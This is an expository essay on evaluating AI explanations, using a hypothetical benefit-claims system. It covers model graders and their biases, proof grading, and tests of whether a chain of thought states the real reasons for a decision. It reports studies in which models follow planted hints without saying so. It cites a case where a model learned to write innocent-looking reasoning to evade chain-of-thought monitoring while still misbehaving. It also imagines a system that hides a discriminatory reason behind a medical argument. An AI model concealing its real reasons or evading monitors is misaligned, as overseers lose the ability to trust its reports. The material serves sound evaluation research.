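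A better method than adding up the marks is to cross out every claim that failed a check and ask whether the rest still supports the decision. A draft that gives the claimant's age as 47 instead of 46 still supports the refusal without that claim. Without the nine-in-ten figure, there is little left except the surgeon's note of good progress, which is weak support for a forecast about the whole year. Long arguments need particular care because small doubts accumulate. If an argument depends on five steps and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 77%. Adding up the marks would also mix soundness and clarity again. If each item earned up to two points, a draft that invented the hospital's figure but was otherwise perfect would score 10 out of 12, the same as a perfectly sound draft that the claimant could not understand.

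Even full marks cannot rule out an infection that the file does not mention, or a refusal that really came from the office code.

### Explanation quality as a measure of performance

In *Explanation as Evaluation* (2026), Groth, Cochez and colleagues nevertheless use grades of this kind to measure the performance of a whole AI system, which they define as the aggregate quality of the explanations it gives for its outputs. The evaluator chooses which qualities to grade, the system explains each output, and people or models score the explanations. The qualities may be logical, such as validity and soundness, or rhetorical, such as clarity and persuasiveness. Nobody needs to know the right answers, so evaluation can continue while the system is in use. Groth and colleagues point out that reviewers already judge scientific papers and legal cases by their evidence and reasoning.

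They also call explanation quality a proxy for performance, which is a more modest claim than defining performance as explanation quality. Researchers can find out whether a proxy is bad by comparing it with the thing it stands for. Under the definition, there is nothing to compare, and a system that wrote excellent explanations for wrong refusals would be performing well.

The demonstration does not test the proxy either. Groth and colleagues describe it as anecdotal, and it concerned a single clinical trial, which compared the experimental drug INM-176 with a standard treatment for Alzheimer-type dementia. They asked language models to explain why INM-176 was more effective. They asked for one set of explanations that was sound and coherent but unclear and unpersuasive, and another that was clear and persuasive but unsound and incoherent. Other language models then scored the explanations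 from 1 to 5, once from a default perspective and once as lay readers.

The scores mostly matched the qualities the researchers requested. However, when Claude 3.5 Haiku graded the deliberately unsound explanation as a lay reader, it raised the soundness score from 1 to 3 and the persuasiveness score from 1 to 4, citing the reader's lack of medical knowledge. GPT-4o-mini gave the same scores in both roles.

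Groth and colleagues never compared the scores with outcomes, so their results provide no evidence that systems with better explanations make better predictions. The results do suggest that model graders can often recognise qualities deliberately put into a text. The lay-reader result is useful for choosing graders, because clarity and persuasiveness depend on the reader in a way that the truth of a premise does not. The benefit office should therefore have a medical or legal expert grade the first five items of its rubric and someone more like the claimant grade the sixth.

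### Mathematical proofs

Good reasons and right answers are most closely connected in mathematics. A proof relies only on what is on the page and on established theorems, and each step either follows or does not. If every step follows from true premises, the conclusion is true, and no unknown fact can make it false.

A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), Grok 3 mini gave the right final answer to 71.5% of problems, but only 6.0% of its solutions were judged correct when graders also checked the steps. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) compares three models that had similar final-answer accuracy but were not equally good at writing proofs. Only 59.5% of the answers from one of them, OpenAI's o3, contained a correct proof.

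Later models write better proofs, but model graders still accept many bad ones. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs that five models had written for university-level problems. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs, with two experts for each problem where possible and a third to settle disagreements. They passed 67.7% of the proofs. Of the seven models that graded the same proofs, DeepSeek-V3 had the pass rate closest to the experts', at 72.2%, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%.

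Even DeepSeek-V3 made many mistakes that its pass rate does not show. It passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed, and these errors partly cancelled out. GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues consider the strongest grader, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed. Its overall pass rate was 74.1%, so the experts had failed about one in six of the proofs it passed. The experts marked proofs down for broken logic and missing assumptions, while the models often gave partial credit for persuasive structure.

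Gonzalez and colleagues also tried a stricter rubric, with an instruction to penalise advanced theorems used without derivation. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts had used the more permissive rubric, so this is not a fair test of whether strict instructions make a grader more accurate. But the scores that the model graders gave also fell only slightly. For example, their average score for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs went from 0.957 to 0.926. Evidently, model graders do not always enforce the instructions in a rubric.

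Scores for style are also misleading unless someone checks soundness first. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) rates models on qualities of their proofs beyond correctness, normally after removing the incorrect proofs. When the incorrect ones stayed in, the ratings of one model, Step-3.5-Flash, shifted by 142 to 326 points on a chess-style scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three comparisons in four. Its incorrect solutions seem to have been shorter and simpler, and a proof can be simple because it skips the difficult part.

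Grading proofs is much easier for models when they are given a reference solution. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, supplied reference solutions to competition problems along with the proofs to be graded. On a sample of 200 proofs, the leading models matched people's pass-or-fail decisions 84% to 88% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, which graded the whole sample for 32 cents, did no worse than Claude Opus 4.7, which cost over $32. Still, when Grayzel passed a proof only if three cheap models all passed it, people had failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed.

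*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about exams. With a detailed rubric, small models gave the same scores as their most expensive counterparts, and the official answer accounted for nearly all of the rubric's value. Without a rubric, scores rose and the graders began to disagree. The benefit office can write a rubric, but it has no official answer for a new claim. A model grading a new draft therefore has to work out much of the decision itself, and it may make the same mistakes as the system it grades.

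### Right answers with flawed reasons

Medical diagnosis is closer to the benefit office's work than mathematics is. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images, on 207 multiple-choice questions from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It answered 81.6% correctly, compared with 77.8% for physicians without outside resources, but the difference was not statistically significant. Physicians with outside resources scored 95.2%.

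The researchers had GPT-4V divide each explanation into a description of the image, the relevant medical knowledge and its reasoning. Physicians then graded each part as correct, partially correct or incorrect, using the journal's answer and explanation as a guide. They found flaws in 35.5% of the explanations that accompanied right answers, or about 60 of 169. The image description was flawed most often, in 27.2% of these explanations, compared with 12.4% for the reasoning and 8.9% for the medical knowledge.

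Some of these flaws matter more than others. In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis from several signs but did not recognise that two skin lesions shown from different angles had the same cause. In another, it chose the right answer without a sound reason for excluding a similar eye condition. The second flaw is more worrying because the next patient might have the condition that GPT-4V failed to rule out. Grading the parts separately showed where the model was likely to fail on new cases, which the 81.6% alone could not show.

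The number of flaws found also depended on the grader. Across the nine specialties, physicians who answered more of the quiz questions correctly tended to find more hidden flaws, with a rank correlation of about 0.92. There were only nine physicians, and each graded different questions. But if the pattern is real, an office with weak graders will tend to overestimate its system, so it should choose graders who could decide the appeals themselves.

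### What expert preference establishes

Experts can also compare two complete answers without scoring the parts. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 contract law professors from 14 US law schools. The professors wrote questions like those students ask after class, and the researchers selected 40. Each professor answered ten questions that other professors had written. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40, and NotebookLM could consult the course textbook. In 2,918 blind comparisons, the professors then chose which of two answers they would rather give to a student.

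The AI answers beat the professors' answers 75.33% of the time on average. The professors also flagged 3.53% of the AI answers and 12.06% of their colleagues' answers as harmful to learning. The rate for professors' answers varied widely, from 1% for one professor to almost 40% for another.

The professors agreed with each other more than their shared preference for the AI answers would explain, which suggests that they were applying a common standard rather than individual taste. Salinas and colleagues also tested whether style could explain the preference. Longer answers tended to win, and length was the strongest predictor they measured, but the AI answers won more often than length, clarity and the other features predicted.

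However, the professors' answers were not their best work, because the researchers had asked them to spend no more than about three minutes on each and to avoid research where possible. Being preferred to those answers does not show that an AI system would be preferred to a carefully researched opinion. The comparisons were also quick, taking about 45 seconds each in a trial run, which is enough time for a professor to notice a familiar mistake in a short answer but not to look up a case she does not remember.

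The study also did not measure accuracy. The professors had labelled 24 of the 40 questions as having a clear answer, or at most a narrow set of compatible ones, so the researchers could have had the answers to those questions marked right or wrong. They recorded only preferences and flags for harm. They also say that the study does not measure how much students learn. In Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study*, Julian Nyarko, who led the research, adds that the team is not advocating wholesale adoption of AI tutors.

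Expert preference therefore shows that qualified people think an answer looks better than the alternative they saw. This is valuable evidence when answers should be judged by the profession's own standard, as they partly should when a lawyer weighs two defensible policies. It is weaker evidence about facts that the experts cannot see or have no time to check. For example, if ten doctors preferred the warehouse worker's refusal to a colleague's hurried note, their preference would not make her more likely to be back at work by February.

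### Measuring agreement between graders

Experts are expensive, so many evaluators use model graders and measure how often these agree with people. Raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose two graders each pass 160 of 200 benefit drafts, as follows.

| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 140 | 20 | 160 |
| First grader fails | 20 | 20 | 40 |
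| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

They agree on 160 drafts, or 80%. But two graders who each passed 80% of drafts at random would agree 68% of the time, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The value here is low because the graders often disagree about which drafts to fail. Of the 60 drafts that at least one grader fails, both fail only 20. If each grader had passed half the drafts and they had still agreed on 80%, kappa would have been 0.6.

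Correcting for chance agreement matters in real studies. In Grayzel's sample, a grader that failed every proof would have agreed with people 71.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0. The leading graders had kappas between about 0.65 and 0.72. *LexRubric* (2026), a test of open-ended legal work, reports that a model grader agreed with legal experts on 79.36% of rubric items. That is almost the same rate as in the benefit example, but the kappa was 0.589, because the grader and the experts would have agreed by chance on only about half of the items.

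Model graders can agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), which uses expert-written rubrics for professional reasoning, GPT-4.1 had an average kappa of 0.605 with two experts, who had a kappa of 0.589 with each other. This is a good reason to use models to grade more drafts than people could read. But matching the agreement between experts is a low standard where experts often disagree. In a study by Jin and colleagues, two physicians who graded the same explanations had a kappa of 0.698 for reasoning but only 0.470 for image descriptions, the part with the most flaws. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research showing that uncertain human labels can make a machine look as good as a person.

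### Biases of model graders

Many model graders favour their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using criteria that a program could verify, such as whether a text contained commas. On some of these tests, models were more than 50% more likely to mark a failed criterion as satisfied when they had written the output themselves. Even GPT-5, whose verdicts on code were right 97% of the time, was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in code from unrelated models. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the bias shifted models' scores by up to ten points. A majority vote among graders from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

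Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to stop AI graders from favoring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every grader ranked its own medical answers higher than outside graders did. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced this bias by about 8%. Seven of the eight graders still showed the bias when the rubric was removed.

Gonzalez and colleagues, however, found almost no favouritism within model families after controlling for proof quality, and *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* reports none when graders had a rubric with the official answer. The bias seems to depend on the task, and nobody has measured it for benefit drafts. The office should at least choose a grader from a different model family than the system writing the drafts.

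Model graders also react to details that should not matter. The experiments in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rubrics without changing what each level meant, so a description worth 5 might now be worth 1. The researchers then converted the scores back to the original scale, but the converted scores often differed from the original ones by more than random variation could explain. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric grading, lists similar effects from the order of the criteria, the labels for the scores and small changes in wording. The office can check for these effects by having its grader score the same drafts with the scale reversed or the criteria reordered.

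Replacing the grader can change the scores too. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same proofs 0.34 points higher, out of 7, than Gemini 3.1 Pro did with the same rubrics. Human grades were closer to the newer version's. If the office made the same upgrade halfway through a year, its drafts would appear to get worse even if their quality stayed the same. It should regrade some of the old drafts with the new version before comparing the two halves of the year.

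### Why agreement is not accuracy

Graders can share mistakes, just as doctors can. If two graders both overlook the blood tests in 30 files, they will agree about all 30 drafts but grade them all wrongly.

Efforts to make graders agree can therefore be wasted. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, used five model graders from three companies to find the rubric clauses on which the graders disagreed most. One of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote those clauses to make them clearer. The researchers had fixed their hypotheses in advance, and they also rewrote an equal number of other clauses for comparison. On a set of news summaries, clarifying the disputed clauses raised the graders' agreement with each other by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that works for more than two graders. Rewriting the other clauses had little effect. But the graders' correlation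 with human experts did not improve, changing by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and chat dialogues, the procedure had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

A clearer rubric may lead every grader to the same misreading. Han and Kim's experiment shows that models can agree more with each other without agreeing more with people. It does not show that the models became less accurate, because the experts' ratings used for comparison are also opinions.

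Agreement with experts on one task may also be weak evidence of agreement on another. Salinas and colleagues wanted to rank more AI systems than the professors had time to compare, so they used Llama 4 Maverick as a substitute. It matched the majority of the professors about as often as the most typical professor did, which made it a reasonable choice for predicting their preferences. But in the study by Gonzalez and colleagues, the same model passed 74.8% of the proofs that experts had failed. Besides the many differences between law answers and proofs, choosing the better of two answers is a different skill from finding the flaw in one.

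The benefit office could test how well a grader catches errors. It could take 100 drafts that experts have checked carefully, plant one serious error in each of 50 of them, such as a false operation date or a missing blood test, and count how many the grader catches. A grader that passed 19 of the 50 flawed drafts would miss 38% of the planted errors, even if it often agreed with other graders. The office would need new errors for each new version of the system or the grader, especially if developers had trained the system to earn high grades.

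## Testing whether the stated reasons produced the decision

Suppose the benefit system refuses everyone whose file carries the harsh office's code, and 95 of the region's next 100 claimants have short illnesses. Expert graders would find a sound medical argument in about 95 of the refusals, and could easily conclude that the system is good at judging recovery. After a mine accident, most of the following 100 claimants have permanent injuries, and the system refuses them too. The graders judged the arguments correctly, but could not use them to predict the system's later decisions because the arguments had not produced the refusals.

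A faithful draft and an unfaithful one may have the same wording, so an evaluator has to change something and see what happens to the decision. She also has to choose which text to test, because many language models write a *chain of thought*, reasoning text that comes before the answer, and it may give different reasons from the letter. The office could keep the chain of thought for its own checks even if the claimant receives only the letter.

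### Planting a cue

The most common test adds a cue that should not affect the answer and checks whether the model's stated reasons mention it when it does. The office could take 200 files that the system grants, add a note that the regional manager expects a refusal, and run them again. If 50 awards become refusals and 20 of those drafts give the note as a reason, the disclosure rate is 40%. The rate excludes the other 150 files because the note did not change their outcome. Some of the 50 decisions might have changed by chance. If six would have changed without the note, it caused only 44 refusals, and the rate could be as high as 20 in 44, or 45%.

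Chen, Benton and colleagues ran such a test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

In March 2026, Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. For each of 498 questions on academic subjects, he chose a wrong answer at random and made every hint point to it. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another told the model that it had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. Others presented the answer as part of the question's metadata, as what the automatic grader expected, or as coming from a stolen answer key. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each type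 of hint. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude Sonnet 4 read its chain of thought and judged whether the model acknowledged relying on the hint.

Across the 10,276 such switches, the rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably better, since size explained only about 7% of the variation between models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues had reported. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated, and that his grader accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. A rate for the benefit system would likewise depend on how explicitly the evaluator worded the manager's note.

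A planted clue also has to influence a model's answer before a test can show whether the model discloses that influence. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes an Anthropic system card, a document describing a model's testing, as saying that Claude Opus 4 used planted clues much less than earlier models did, "making our existing assessments less informative". A model that ignores one kind of clue, such as a professor's opinion, may still follow another, such as an office code, without saying so.

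There is disagreement about how to interpret cases in which the answer does not change. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases, and that many failed to mention the cue even then. It treats this omission as hidden unfaithfulness. That seems too harsh if the cue had no effect, because a justification need not list everything that played no part in the decision. But if the model seriously considered the cue before rejecting it, a reader would want to know, since a slightly stronger cue might have changed the answer.

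### What counts as an admission

The measured rate also depends on how acknowledgements are identified. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 switches. A search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" found acknowledgements in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three model graders for the cases without such phrases raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer, found acknowledgements in 69.7%. The table compares the last two methods.

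| Hint | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor favours this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| You chose this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The metadata gives this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| A stolen key gives this answer | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| The grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |

The difference is large for the professor's opinion because a text can mention something without admitting that it affected the decision. A draft might read, "The regional manager expects a refusal, but the medical evidence decides the matter." A phrase search would count this as an acknowledgement, but if the manager's note caused the refusal, the sentence is more misleading than leaving the note out. For the professor hints, the phrase search and panel classified 883 chains of thought as acknowledgements that Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and the reverse happened only twice.

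The choice of method also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by the phrase search and panel but seventh by Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young does not claim that any method is correct and recommends reporting the range. The benefit office could choose a method according to its purpose. A mention is enough to alert a clerk to something improper in a file, but anyone relying on the stated reasons needs to know whether they include the ones that affected the decision.

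The office also needs to keep the chain of thought. In a third paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched models' thinking texts and final answers separately for hint-related keywords. When a model followed a hint, the keywords appeared only in the thinking text in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93% of its thinking texts but in none of its 819 answers. Some of these matches are probably accidental, because the keywords included ordinary words such as "source" and "evaluation" and the thinking texts were usually longer than the answers. Even so, a claimant who receives only the letter would probably miss many influences that an auditor with the chain of thought could find.

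### Changing a factor the reasons call decisive

Planting a cue tests for one influence the evaluator thought of in advance. She can also check whether the reasons in the draft matter as much as it implies. The warehouse worker's refusal depends mainly on the hospital's nine-in-ten figure. If the evaluator changes that figure in the file to four in ten, the system's estimated chance of a long absence should rise steeply, and the refusal should probably become an award. If the system still refuses, something else may have decided the case.

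The evaluator tests whether the decision depends on the facts the draft cites, even if those facts ought not to matter. The paired files used as consistency checks instead tested whether the system responds to facts that ought to matter. The draft that refuses a claimant for missing two physiotherapy appointments would pass if the system granted the award once the missed appointments were removed from the file.

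The change has to be large enough that a system relying on the figure would decide differently. If the figure fell only to eight in ten, such a system could reasonably still refuse. A draft may also give two reasons that are each sufficient, so changing only one will not change the decision. The evaluator should therefore change the hospital's figure and the surgeon's note of good progress separately, then together.

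*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) used a test of this sort to study the common shortcut of measuring faithfulness only on questions that the model answered correctly. Pan and Pan gave models arithmetic problems in which each result feeds into later steps, changed one intermediate value, and had a program compute the new answer. A model passed if its answer to the edited problem matched the program's.

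GLM-5.3 correctly answered 51.5% of 1,000 original problems. It passed the test on 50.7% of all the problems and 58.1% of those it had originally answered correctly, which implies a pass rate of only about 43% on those it had got wrong. Scoring only the problems it answered correctly would have raised its measured faithfulness by 7.4 percentage points.

The size of this bias has an exact formula. Let *A* be 1 if the model responds appropriately to the change and 0 if it does not, and let *C* be 1 if its original answer was correct and 0 if not. Then

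bias = Cov(*A*, *C*) ÷ *P*(*C* = 1),

where the covariance measures how far appropriate responses and correct answers go together. Suppose the office tests 1,000 old decisions, of which 800 were right. The system responds appropriately in 600 of the right cases and 80 of the wrong ones. Its rate is 68% overall but 75% among the right decisions. The covariance is 0.60 − 0.68 × 0.80 = 0.056, and dividing by 0.80 gives the seven-point difference. By leaving out the wrong decisions, the office would ignore the cases in which it most needs to know what drove the system.

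Evidence for a bias this large in practice is limited. In three other models that made mistakes, the differences were 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, and chance could explain the two smaller ones. Problems with fewer operations were easier, and variation in the number of operations accounted for about 43% of GLM-5.3's gap. Passing also required the right answer to the edited problem, so a model whose reasoning was faithful could fail because it was bad at arithmetic. The benefit office could not copy the design exactly, because no program can compute the right decision for an edited file. It could only check whether the decision or the stated probability moved in the expected direction.

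### Removing or corrupting a step

The evaluator can also leave the file unchanged and edit the reasoning. She deletes the sentence about the hospital's figure from the system's chain of thought and has the system decide from what is left. If it still refuses, the refusal did not depend on that sentence.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the stated reasoning of 16 models to see whether the answer changed. Removing a sentence changed the answer of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks. It changed GPT-5.4's answer only 0.1% of the time when the task was to judge whether short film reviews were positive or negative.

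Basu and Chakraborty's test does not establish that GPT-5.4's reasoning here is decorative, as they claim. For a review that read "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote five steps, any one of which alone was enough to produce the answer "negative". A careful person might also give several sufficient reasons for a conclusion, and would not change her mind if someone deleted one of them. Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on maths problems was 94 percentage points higher with written reasoning than without, yet removing a single sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time. It evidently needed to write out its reasoning but could usually manage without any one sentence, perhaps because it could work out the missing step again.

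A changed answer is not conclusive either. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an edited chain of thought may be unlike anything the model would write itself. The model may then behave unpredictably because the text is strange, whether or not the missing step was important.

Planting a specific error can help separate these explanations. Suppose the evaluator moves the warehouse worker's last day at work from February back to the previous June, as in the paired files, but only in the reasoning. A system that relies on its written reasoning should then favour an award more often. If the edit merely disrupted the system, its decisions should not shift so consistently in one direction. But the file still contains the true date, so a system that corrects the error will also leave its decision unchanged. If it does so without mentioning the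 correction, its reasoning is incomplete, but that is hardly a reason to distrust the decision.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal computations can investigate some of these questions more directly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used a sparse autoencoder, a program that splits a model's internal activity into many features that researchers treat as concepts. They had each model answer a question directly and then again after writing out its reasoning. They identified the concepts active in both runs at the moment of answering, erased them from the direct run, and measured how much the probability of the answer fell.

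In five small models and four sets of questions, the two runs generally shared many concepts. Erasing the shared concepts reduced the probability of the answer far more than erasing the same number of other active concepts, which had almost no effect. But the amount of overlap poorly predicted how much the shared concepts mattered. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median effect only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The concepts that mattered also did not always appear in the chain of thought.

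The benefit office would therefore be wrong to trust a medical argument just because medical concepts are active when the system decides. Those concepts would probably be active whenever the system read a medical file, even if the office code determined the decision. Wang and colleagues also tested only questions that the model answered the same way with and without reasoning, so their results do not cover cases where reasoning changed the answer. An office that pays to use a company's model over the internet usually cannot examine the model's internal activity.

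### Predicting the next decision

An explanation that accurately describes how a system decides should help a reader predict what the system will do next. To test this, the office chooses 100 new files that resemble old ones but differ in some facts. One group of readers sees the old files and the system's decisions. A second group also sees the explanations. Both groups predict the decisions on the new files, and the office then runs the system on those files to check the predictions. If the first group predicts 60 of the 100 decisions correctly and the second predicts 75, the explanations helped readers predict 15 more decisions.

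This is an outcome test, but it measures the system's decision rather than the claimant's health, which makes it much easier to run. The office gets its results the same day instead of next February. It can see the system's decision in every case, though it may never learn what happened to the people it refused. The office can also run the test on files for invented claimants.

For the same reason, the test cannot show that the decisions are right. If a draft accurately gave the claimant's office code as the reason the system refused her, readers could predict almost every decision in her region, even though those decisions would be bad.

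The office needs a baseline to interpret the score of 75. If the system refused 75 of the 100 claimants, a reader who predicted "refused" every time would do just as well without reading anything. Readers might also do well by working out the right decision themselves, without using the explanations. To address this second problem, Hase and Potts (2026), in one experiment in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use a language model as the reader and keep only new questions on which it disagrees with the tested model about the right answer. The reader then has to rely on the tested model's reasoning to predict its answer. The office could likewise favour files on which the system's decisions surprised its clerks.

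The 15-point gain is also uncertain because each group has only 100 predictions. If the two sets of predictions are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 28 points. A gain of 15 could also mean that the explanations corrected 25 predictions and spoiled ten. Those ten would be worth studying because the explanations would have given readers a false idea of how the system works.

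Even with the explanations, readers got 25 predictions wrong. Some of these errors may be the readers' own, but if most of the 25 files come from the harsh office's region, the explanations probably leave out something about that region. Unlike planting a cue, this check could reveal the omission even if nobody had thought of the office code beforehand.

### Training explanations to be predictive

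Hase and Potts also turn this test into a training method. In one version, the model answers a question containing a cue, such as a professor's opinion. A second language model, called the simulator, reads the question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. Training rewards reasoning that leads the simulator to the right prediction and discourages reasoning that does not. To be rewarded, the reasoning must therefore show correctly whether the cue changed the answer.

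When the reasoning fails, the model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite it so that the simulator predicts correctly. Hase and Potts found this about five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone, which relies on the model producing faithful reasoning by itself.

They score the results by multiplying the proportion of influenced answers that the simulator detects by the proportion of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies, then taking the square root. A simulator that detects 80% of the influenced answers and correctly identifies 90% of the uninfluenced ones scores √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 85%. One that labels every answer as influenced scores zero. Training raised this score by 35 points for questions with cues. In a second version of the method, the simulator predicts the model's answers to related questions with no planted cue, and training improved accuracy by only two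 points. That smaller gain is more relevant to the benefit office, which does not know in advance which hidden factor to look for.

The improvement did not extend to cues that argued against an answer. A benefit system trained to admit when a note recommending refusal influenced it might therefore still conceal the influence of a note warning against an award, even though the two notes amount to the same advice when the only possible decisions are to award or refuse.

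The training is also not designed to make the model use better evidence. A model can keep deferring to the professor as long as its reasoning makes that clear. This would still be progress for the benefit office, since a clerk can catch a system that openly refuses people because of their office code.

Rewarding disclosure is safer than penalising suspicious reasoning. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which developers based part of a model's reward on monitoring its chain of thought. The model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave. Hase and Potts's method gives a model less reason to do this, because concealing a cue that changed the answer misleads the simulator. But a model could still learn to disclose only the kinds of influence that appear in training. Hase and Potts kept six of their twelve cues out of training to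 test for this, and the office should likewise withhold some cues from its own developers.

### The dispute over chain of thought

Barez and colleagues argue, more narrowly than their paper's title suggests, that a chain of thought does not explain a model's answer unless someone has verified it. They set four requirements for a faithful chain of thought: the steps must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, the text must include every important factor, and the reasoning must be sound. The medical argument that hides the role of the office code fails the first three. Barez and colleagues are inconsistent about the fourth, which they call not strictly required but also list among jointly necessary conditions. It is clearer to keep soundness separate, since an auditor wants an accurate account of the reasoning even when the reasoning is bad.

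Researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity as it added 36 and 59, and found that it partly used something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The answer was right and the method was valid, but the explanation was not a full account of what the model had done.

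Barez and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought. In 217 of them, the method or a safety argument depended on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's computation. The proportion was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers). An earlier version, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), put the total at 244 and the share for autonomous systems at 63%, compared with 38% in the later version. The numbers evidently depend on how the papers were classified, but both versions suggest that the assumption is common.

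METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, agrees that people should not take everything in a chain of thought at face value. But its experiments in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) suggest that the text might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. METR recommends thinking of a chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps a model with long or complicated tasks, rather than as a story about its reasoning. A model that needs the scratchpad for a task will have difficulty doing that task without leaving a trace there.

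METR tested whether models' chains of thought revealed their use of clues by giving them clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect this. Monitoring detected complex reasoning more reliably than simple reasoning.

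Whether a monitor could detect a hidden influence on the benefit system therefore depends largely on how complicated the influence is. Refusing everyone with a certain office code takes no working out, so a system could easily do it without writing anything down, and METR's result offers little reassurance in that case. A system might instead estimate what each claimant would cost, compare the total with the quarterly budget, and refuse the most expensive claims until the figures balanced. It would probably have to write some of that down, and a monitor would have a good chance of noticing.

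Barez and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend continuing to use chains of thought for monitoring, and they acknowledge that a model may depend on its written reasoning in difficult tasks. The two positions lead to similar practical advice. The office has good reason to investigate if a chain of thought mentions the office code, but little reason to feel reassured if it doesn't, because chains of thought often omit simple influences.

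Barez and colleagues respond to the objection that it is unfair to demand faithfulness from a machine when people also rationalise their decisions. They reply that people's stated reasons can be checked against documents and other evidence, that training can teach a model to hide its objectives, and that researchers may inspect a model's internals in a way that nobody may inspect a person's mind. The first reply is weak here, because a clerk can compare a draft with the file whether a person or a machine wrote it. The other two are stronger. A human official who refused everyone from one region would also cause a scandal if discovered, but the office has better means of discovering such a pattern in a machine.

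### Good reasons or actual reasons

Some people doubt that the system's actual reasons matter at all. Barez and colleagues describe a medical version of this view. A model might reach a correct diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases, then justify it with textbook knowledge. A doctor can still use this unfaithful justification to understand and verify the diagnosis. The philosophers Muralidharan and Savulescu defend the general principle that a decision needs good reasons, which need not be the reasons that produced it.

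For a single decision, this argument is persuasive. Suppose the system refused the warehouse worker's claim because of her office code, but a doctor then reads her whole file, checks the hospital's figures and agrees that she will probably be back at work within the year. The refusal now rests on reasoning that a competent person has checked and accepted, and the office code has no effect on how quickly her back will heal. Mathematicians similarly accept a proof if its steps are valid, even if its author first guessed the theorem.

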